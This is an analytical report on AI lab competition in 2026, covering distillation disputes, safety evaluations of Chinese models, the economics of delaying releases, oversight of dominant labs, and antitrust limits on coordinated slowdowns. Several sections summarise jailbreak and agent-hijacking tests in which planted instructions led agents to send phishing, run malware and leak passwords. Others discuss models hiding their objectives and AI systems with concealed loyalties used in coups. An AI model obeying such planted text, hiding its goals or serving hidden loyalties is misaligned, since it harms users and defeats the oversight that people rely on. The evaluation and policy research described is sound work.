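In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms of service. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's distillation while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

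Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method and that labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where industry standard practice begins. Critics also replied that Anthropic had trained on other people's work without permission. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This criticism weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but does not address the concern about lost safeguards.

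It is also unclear how much the followers gained, because Anthropic counted exchanges, not improvements in the followers' models. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic claimed that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, a claim that supports the chip export controls it has long favoured. In May Anthropic asked for legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests the law was unsettled.

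### Tests of the followers' safeguards

In September 2025, CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST summarizes the work in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the tests did not include any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

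CAISI tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions where AI agents would find them during their work. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The US commerce secretary used the results politically, presenting them as proof that "American AI dominates", but the gaps are too wide for presentation to explain.

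A July 2026 test of a newer Chinese model, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), had more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten long tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating any malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

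GLM-5.2 had therefore improved most on hijacking, which hurts the customer who runs the agent, and did worse on requests that could hurt strangers. One model is weak evidence, but the pattern is what we would expect if a follower invested mainly in the safety its customers notice.

Later tests also found weak limits on hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*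 suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which would mean that copying passes on only part of a capability.

GLM-5.3 came closer to the frontier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but never worked on the protected Claude models they tried. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

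### Withholding a capability for three months

Suppose a leader finishes a model that is very good at hacking. It can release the model now or withhold it for three months. A follower will match it in four months and publish the weights with no working safeguards.

Suppose criminals cause one unit of expected harm a month when they can use an unprotected model, and 0.2 units when they can use only the leader's model, whose safeguards stop most misuse. Suppose also that an unprotected model becomes available after four months. If the leader releases at once, the first year has four months at 0.2 and eight at 1, a total of 8.8 units. If it waits three months, the year has three months with no harm, one at 0.2 and eight at 1, a total of 8.2. Waiting reduces the year's expected harm by only about 7 percent.

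The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Release at once | Withhold for three months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 8.8 | 8.2 | 7% |
| The leader's safeguards do not work | 12 | 9 | 25% |
| Defenders use the wait to cut all later harm by 30% | 8.8 | 5.7 | 35% |
| The follower has to copy the released model, so it also arrives three months later | 8.8 | 5.8 | 34% |
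| The follower's safeguards are as good as the leader's | 2.4 | 1.8 | 25% |

Withholding is most useful when the leader does not trust its own safeguards, when defenders still have work to do, or when the follower depends on copying. Withholding does nothing directly once the follower has arrived, so a leader that waited six months would gain only one month more than if it had waited three. A longer lag barely changes the benefit of a three-month wait. If the follower took seven months, as Barry suggests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the wait would still save 0.6 units, or 9 percent of a smaller total.

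Good safeguards on the follower's model would reduce risk far more than a delay by the leader. They would cut the risk from 8.8 to 2.4 even if the leader released at once, which is more than ten times the reduction the leader can achieve by waiting in the basic case. This is the strongest reason for a leader to give its safety methods away, but it applies only to models that run on the developer's servers, because users can remove the safeguards from open weights.

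The Mythos case resembles the row about defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that organizations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. Defenders therefore had a head start, but it was short, and finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner fixes it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the fixes prevented.

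Anthropic proposes to deal with free-riding by lengthening the lead. It wants the United States to tighten chip controls and deter distillation, which it thinks could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead. It argues that labs in a close race feel pressure to release models without prudent tests. In the example, if the follower took a year to arrive, the first year's risk would fall to 2.4 even if the leader didn't wait. But the follower would still arrive, and the public would be safer afterwards only if defenders had used the extra time. Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives a reason to doubt that a leader with a longer lead would use it to be more cautious.

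### Does safety sell?

Free-riding would matter less if customers paid the leader for being safer. Protection against hijacking is the easiest kind of safety to sell, because a company is harmed directly when its AI agent leaks the company's passwords. Some buyers also seem to care where a model comes from. CTGT's chief executive told Semafor that financial firms and other regulated businesses had hesitated to use models built on Chinese open releases, partly because inherited censorship might distort their results. Anthropic's large share of the spending on Vercel may also reflect trust, but better performance could explain much of it.

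DeepSeek's popularity is evidence against the idea. Downloads of its models rose by nearly 1,000 percent after January 2025, according to NIST, despite the weaknesses CAISI measured. Downloads are free, some come from people who are only experimenting, and most of the growth came before CAISI published its results. Even so, The Straits Times attributes the popularity of open-weight models to low cost and the freedom to modify them, and that freedom also lets users remove the safeguards.

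Safeguards that protect other people are harder to sell than protection against hijacking. They can even make a product less useful to the customer, because a filter that blocks strangers' requests for help attacking software may also block the customer's own security work.

A lab that makes money from being safer has a reason to keep its best methods to itself, which conflicts with the case for sharing them. The conflict is milder when customers pay for something that a follower cannot copy from a published paper. Azoulay and colleagues count safety and governance procedures among the assets that protect established AI firms, and a follower cannot acquire a trained testing team by reading about its methods. A lab could publish its method for detecting hijacked agents and still charge a bank for running the monitoring, responding to incidents at night and showing the bank's auditors several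 years of records.

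## Could a dominant developer escape outside oversight?

A bank that pays a lab to monitor its AI agents can switch to another lab if the bank's auditors are unhappy. If one lab were years ahead of the rest, the bank would have little choice but to stay with it, and a government that relied on that lab would have the same problem. A developer with such a lead might be able to ignore regulators, customers and its own staff. No lab is that far ahead today, so the evidence comes from dominant companies in other industries and from clashes between the labs and the US government in 2026.

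### From market power to political power

Zingales (2017) argues in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* that market power gives a company both more ability to influence politics and more need to do so. He calls the danger a "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. A company uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money.

Laws and contracts leave gaps, so a company can profit by influencing how officials fill them. Cash bribes are illegal and fairly rare, so much of this influence rests on promises, such as a well-paid job for an official who leaves government. Officials will believe such a promise only if they expect the company to still exist in ten years. During the 2008 financial crisis, an offer from JP Morgan was worth more than one from Citigroup, which might have failed. A very profitable company also has more reason to seek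 influence, because politicians might take its profits away. It can then use that influence to keep competitors out, which makes it richer and more influential. The East India Company received a 15-year trading monopoly from the English Crown in 1600 and kept part of it until 1833 with the help of loans, lobbying and bribes.

A lab with a durable lead would fit this description well. It could promise officials future jobs, and it would worry that a new law could end its lead. Zingales is less concerned about temporary market power, because the prospect of gaining it encourages companies to innovate. But he also argues that companies have more reason to corrupt politics when the winner takes nearly everything, so labs could start doing so while they are still competing for the lead.

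Much of Zingales's evidence is individual cases, and some are weaker than they look. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, concluded that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, but the commissioners dropped the case. Zingales wonders whether 427 White House visits by people from Google and associated companies between 2009 and October 2015 played a part. The FTC closed the case in January 2013, so many of those visits came too late to influence the decision. A court ruled against Google in 2024, so the company avoided this check for about a decade.

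### What the labs spend in Washington

Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, each a company record. The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's total, which is higher than the sum of the three because the companies use different accounting methods. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) puts first-half spending at $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, which brings their nine-month totals to about $5.6 million and $3.8 million.

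Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fast from a low base. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. It now spends about $2 million a quarter, which is the least Microsoft usually spends. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

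These amounts are still tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent about 1.3 cents on lobbying for every $100 it earned in the third quarter, and Google spent 2 cents per $100 in 2014, according to Zingales's figures. He suggests that companies spend so little because the public is too badly organized to offer much opposition, and because officials who hope for a job later need no payment now. With this explanation, high and low spending both seem to confirm the theory, so Zingales recommends judging companies' power by what they get.

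By that test the labs' record is mixed. AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to ban state AI laws, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell what a company wanted from a filing that only lists topics. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but Anthropic has asked Congress to impose rules on every lab.

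Anthropic's support for rules can also serve its business. It lobbied on export controls, and the tighter chip controls it favours would hold back Chinese competitors. Zingales lists the ability to present self-interest as a noble cause among the sources of a company's influence. But a policy can be both profitable and sensible, so a business benefit does not prove that Anthropic is insincere.

The lobbying totals leave out election spending. Zingales thinks companies matter less in elections than rich individuals do, because a company that backs one party offends half its customers. A lab's founders can spend their own money. Anthropic's seven founders each hold more than 240 million of its shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity.

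### Systems that only the lab can see

Regulators and customers learn much less about a model that a lab keeps for its own staff, a practice known as internal deployment, than about one they can use themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, argues that labs may increasingly keep their best models for internal use.

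The argument that a dominant developer could escape outside oversight has three premises. The first is that a model able to do AI research would be worth more to a lab as a researcher than as a product. Keeping it private would also stop competitors from learning from it. The second is that labs have weaker reasons to make internal models safe, since neither customers nor reviewers see the mistakes, and safeguards often make a model less useful. The third is that outsiders would not notice how fast the lab was progressing. Better algorithms need no new data centres, so there might be no large chip orders or building sites to reveal its progress.

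A hypothetical calculation in the paper shows how quickly a lab could pull ahead. Suppose better algorithms currently let a lab reach the same performance with a third as much computing power each year. If AI researchers tripled that yearly gain, from threefold to ninefold, the lab would make a year's normal progress in six months, and its next model might speed up progress again. Regulators who take a year to investigate would be judging a system the lab had already replaced, perhaps more than once.

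Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of their argument is speculative because outsiders know little about how labs use their models internally. Their best evidence in 2025 was that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it and had a tool called Voice Engine for over a year. They also don't consider the revenue a lab would lose by keeping its best models internal. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models and has large computing bills, so it could not keep its best models off the market for long unless using them internally earned it money.

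The concern about secrecy has firmer support. For more than 30 years, DuPont delayed liability for polluting the water near a West Virginia factory, partly by using trade secret law to hide information, according to research that Zingales describes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that AI companies' legal duties begin mainly when they release a system to outsiders, and that governments can see little of what happens before then. Stix and colleagues are more hopeful about the law, having examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

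The July attack on Hugging Face became public because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. If a system quietly gave bad results or weakened a lab's own safety research, there would be no outside victim to report it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take the worry about hidden systems further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. They argue that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, but that a few leaders could seize power without them if AI systems could do their jobs. In the paper's three scenarios, the leaders build AI systems that are loyal to them personally, hide such loyalties in systems that others use, or have sole access to the most powerful systems. All three would require much more capable AI than exists now. A competitor with an equally good model would make sole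 access impossible, but would not reveal loyalties hidden in the leading developer's model.

### Fewer comparisons and fewer employers

An inspector who visits several labs can compare them. If one says a test would take six months, the inspector can ask why another finished it in six weeks. If one lab dominates, the inspector has only that lab's account of what is possible. Older and smaller models offer some comparison, but they would not show how hard it is to test a more capable one.

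Competitors also watch each other's political activity. Zingales argues that when an industry has fewer, larger companies, their interests conflict less, which harms the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may want different things from an export rule, so lawmakers may hear more than one account of its effects. A dominant lab's lobbyist would be opposed mostly by volunteers and academics.

A dominant lab might also have more control over the people who understand its work. Zingales counts a company's hold on a specialized job market as a source of political power, since experts avoid offending the only employer in their field. Those experts would include university researchers and government inspectors as well as employees. Stix and colleagues add that AI could replace much of the staff, so a threat to strike would have little effect.

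Anthropic exists because its founders were able to quit OpenAI in late 2020 and then raise money to compete with it. If AI research became so expensive that nobody could start a new lab, unhappy employees could still resign and speak publicly, but they would have to give up their careers to do it.

Employees' ability to leave easily can also weaken a board's oversight. The staff revolt at OpenAI reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman because most employees could threaten to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Employees of a dominant lab would have had a weaker threat, so the board's decision might have stood.

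### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

If outside checks weaken, the company's internal rules matter more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate voting power from financial stake.

| Class | Held by | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
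| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic presents the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The Trust is supposed to have five members with no financial interest in Anthropic and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. One member is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

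Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The rules also protect the founders' position in smaller ways. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the Trust can choose most of its board, so Nasdaq exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

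Anthropic's founder voting arrangement was designed partly to protect the company from investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own and that new shares cannot dilute them. This gives managers more room to delay a model when shareholders want sales, but it also takes power from shareholders who might have complained about risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Power at Anthropic is at least split among seven people, who vote on how to use their share, instead of being held by one person.

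Since a reorganization in October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint the company's whole board. This is formally a stronger position than the Trust's. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the reorganization took effect, so largely the same people were checking their own decisions.

Neither arrangement depends on competitors, so both could survive if one lab became dominant. But both depend on insiders telling trustees and directors the truth. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. In that case, even honest managers could unknowingly mislead the Trust.

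### What the government did to the leading labs

In 2026 the US government showed that it could badly hurt a leading lab. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, since that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation that treats its products as a danger to national security.

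Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the Pentagon's label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of significant damage to its reputation however the lawsuit ended.

The government also restricted model releases. Kommersant's *FT* (2026), summarizing the *Financial Times*, reports that in June the administration made Anthropic limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later lifted the limits. Fakti.bg adds that officials used export controls to impose the limits. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and officials reportedly discussed taking stakes in leading AI companies. Later in the year, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands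 for information about safety incidents and privacy.

These cases suggest that a leading lab is not beyond a government's reach. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by PYMNTS, described AI as an export-controlled technology, a building programme, a defence purchase and a liability question all at once. Each of these gives officials a way to pressure a lab. Labs also need electricity and protection from foreign spies, and Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer both in return for information about internal models.

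But a government can have power over a lab without overseeing its safety. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction on its models, which would discourage other labs from setting similar limits. Zingales wants a balance in which neither the state nor companies can dominate the other. AIER, a US free-market research institute, objected that he had overlooked the possibility that governments could in practice take control of companies. He does discuss governments that seize profits or hand out monopolies, but reported talk of government stakes in AI labs makes the objection more pressing.

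Competition also mattered in the Pentagon dispute, because federal agencies could replace Claude with good substitutes from OpenAI, Google and others. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, the order to stop using Claude would have deprived the government of its best tools for finding flaws in its own software. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could gain political power without seeking it if governments came to rely on its systems for critical work.

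### One or two labs are easier to inspect than twenty

Suppose a regulator employs 60 experts and needs ten to understand what one lab is doing internally, so it can cover six labs properly. With two labs it can send 30 experts to each, and with twenty it must leave fourteen unexamined or cover them all poorly.

With more labs, there are also more chances for one to conceal a serious danger. If each lab independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with two labs and 64 percent with twenty. Two labs would match the risk of twenty only if each had about a 40 percent chance, so political influence would have to weaken inspections a great deal to make the risks equal. However, this comparison assumes that every hidden danger is equally bad, and a dominant lab would probably have the most dangerous systems to hide.

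Governments have curbed dominant companies before, but slowly. AT&T's breakup came ten years after the Justice Department sued. Zingales estimates that American reformers took four decades to reduce the political power that big business gained in the late nineteenth century. If a lab could make a year's progress in six months, remedies that slow would come too late.

| Check | If one lab is far ahead |
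|---|---|
| Government stops buying from the lab | Much weaker, because there is no good substitute |
| Export controls and limits on release | Still legally possible, but costly for a government that relies on the lab |
| Legal demands for information | Still possible, if officials know what to ask for |
| Lawsuits | Still possible, but slow |
| Comparison with other labs | Mostly gone |
| Employees leaving for a competitor | Mostly gone, though they can still speak out |
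| Trusts, foundations and boards | Unaffected on paper, but dependent on information from insiders |
| Inspectors inside the lab | Easier to concentrate, but with nothing to compare |

The checks that survive a developer's dominance are mostly legal powers. Those that fail mostly depend on people having an alternative to the developer, so a single competitor would restore several of them. A second lab six months behind would give the government another supplier, employees another place to work and inspectors another set of tests. Its models would also show outsiders roughly what the leader could do six months earlier, even if the leader had released nothing.

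## Can rival labs agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

A second lab close behind the leader gives governments, employees and inspectors an alternative, but it also means the leader again risks losing its place if it waits. An agreement that every lab will wait for the same length of time could remove that risk. However, competition authorities usually suspect a cartel when rivals agree to hold back a product.

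### What a shared delay would cost

The hypothetical lab with a one-month lead gave up between $0.8 billion and $3.5 billion by testing a new model for two extra months while its rival kept to schedule. If the rival also delays by two months, the lab still gets its month alone on the market, and its customers never see a better model elsewhere. It loses only two months of the new model's ordinary income, or $200 million. The loss is the same with a four-month lead, so under an agreement even a lab in a close race could delay at less cost than a clear leader acting alone.

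But each lab would gain by cheating. If the lab with the one-month lead promised to wait and then released its model immediately, it would have the market to itself for three months instead of one and earn an extra $800 million. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing only if each can quickly see what the other is doing, so an agreement would need a way to monitor its members.

An agreement would also protect the labs only from one another. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If they slowed down more than that, developers outside the agreement would pull ahead.

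### From a staff letter to shared limits

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Days later, OpenAI proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

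In July, staff from rival labs signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which drew more than 1,200 signatures, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Management was also involved. OpenAI helped with the wording, and NDTV lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In its own statement, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

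Amodei brought the date forward on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal problems, describes them in detail:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
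2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer continued. Labs might also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Democracies negotiate with other governments, including China's. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest deal, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI among the hardest.

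Only the second and third steps depend on other labs or governments. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote.

Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon and promised to match the first step, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the labs to slow down without the government, saying their proposal was otherwise a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Trump rejected a slowdown. In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally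 Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, took up part of Amodei's first step and none of his limits on pace. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to enter systems they should leave alone.
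2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. Outside auditors make their own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly and set safety standards. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. The deal lets each lab set its own pace, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model, and it raises few antitrust problems.

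On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing two principles for developers to share, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The second would require a developer to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new threshold. They argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground.

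One proposal is to set thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity would be hard to use as a limit by itself, because labs would have to measure it on the same text, and later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting words. OpenAI proposed combining perplexity with other tests and published its own progress on the measure, even though rivals could learn from it.

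Amodei published his second essay the same day, asking Congress for binding rules. In the eleven weeks since his first, there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### Sharing a warning or agreeing on a date

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering benefits, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less.

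A lab that pauses on its own doesn't break the rules against cartels, because it has made no agreement with other labs. If several labs agree to pause, a court could treat their agreement as a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes a scheme in which each lab tells the others when one of its models fails a safety test, and all of them stop developing similar models until the problem is under control. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but also one of the hardest to defend in court.

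OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent, but Felstead points out that the project would presumably have to accept the help, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

| What the labs do | Likely legal treatment | Main danger |
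|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses alone | Lawful | Rivals overtake it |
| Labs warn one another about attacks and weaknesses | Low risk | Conversations drift into product plans |
| Labs test one another's unreleased models | Rule of reason, with an uncertain result | Each lab learns what its rivals will sell and roughly when |
| Labs adopt a common safety standard | Usually rule of reason | The standard shuts out newcomers |
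| Labs agree to pause at a danger threshold | Unsettled, possibly illegal per se | Lawsuits, and slower progress for customers |
| Labs agree on release dates or training limits | Most likely to count as a limit on output | The same, with a weaker safety argument if no danger triggers the limit |

Uncertainty about antitrust law may be enough to discourage labs from cooperating. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can normally recover three times their losses, so a lab that misjudged the law could pay heavily.

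Good intentions are a weak antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that defended a joint pause by saying that rivalry makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument. They would do better to show that the agreement improved their products, as a joint testing programme might. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would see a promise to invest together in safety research, with each lab setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

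The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already relaxes antitrust law for joint research. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and participants can limit their liability to actual losses. But the act does not cover agreements that restrict output, so it would protect a joint safety laboratory but not an agreement to pause development.

### How far the cybersecurity precedent goes

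In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said they were unlikely to object to properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats. The policy covers technical details, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, but not prices, costs, output or business plans. The following year Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts such exchanges from antitrust law when companies make them for security purposes.

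Much AI safety work resembles sharing cybersecurity threats, as when a lab tells its rivals about a trick for getting past safeguards. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that the 2014 U.S. antitrust statement on sharing cybersecurity information is a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive methods, but does not settle questions about capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. If a lab warns that its unreleased model can break into banks and that it will withhold the model until March, the warning may help rivals check their own models, but they can also use the date to work out how long they can wait without losing customers.

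### What officials and scholars want

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has been the most openly suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left room for safety work, invited labs to bring him specific concerns, and said the department was considering guidance.

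Two officials from the previous administration also opposed special treatment. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said AI had no exemption from existing laws, which could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

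None of these four positions gives labs permission to agree on pace. When the officials agree that safety cooperation is mostly legal, they mean the upper rows of the table, while Amodei's request for waivers concerns the lower ones. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, but they could still have very little room for a joint slowdown.

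Legal scholars and practitioners propose three kinds of protection. An exemption removes some conduct from the law altogether, and normally only Congress can grant one. A safe harbour protects companies that meet stated conditions. Guidance explains how officials plan to enforce the law, but it does not bind courts, state prosecutors or customers who sue.

Felstead would amend the research act to allow limits on output that respond to a proven danger, if the process is public, temporary and open to review. In the meantime, he wants the agencies to restore and update their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against withdrawing them. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a particular plan.

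Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, opposed an antitrust exemption, and several wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The panel still discussed guidance as something the agencies might issue, and no new guidance, published review letter or exemption bill on AI safety appears to have come out between October and early December.

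American permission would not be enough for labs that also sell in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that Amodei wants an American waiver and that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. The EU's treaty prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, except those that bring enough benefit to consumers, and companies generally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. An EU regulation favours joint research partly because it brings products to market faster, according to a passage quoted by Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, whereas a pause would delay products.

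### Would an exemption protect the incumbents?

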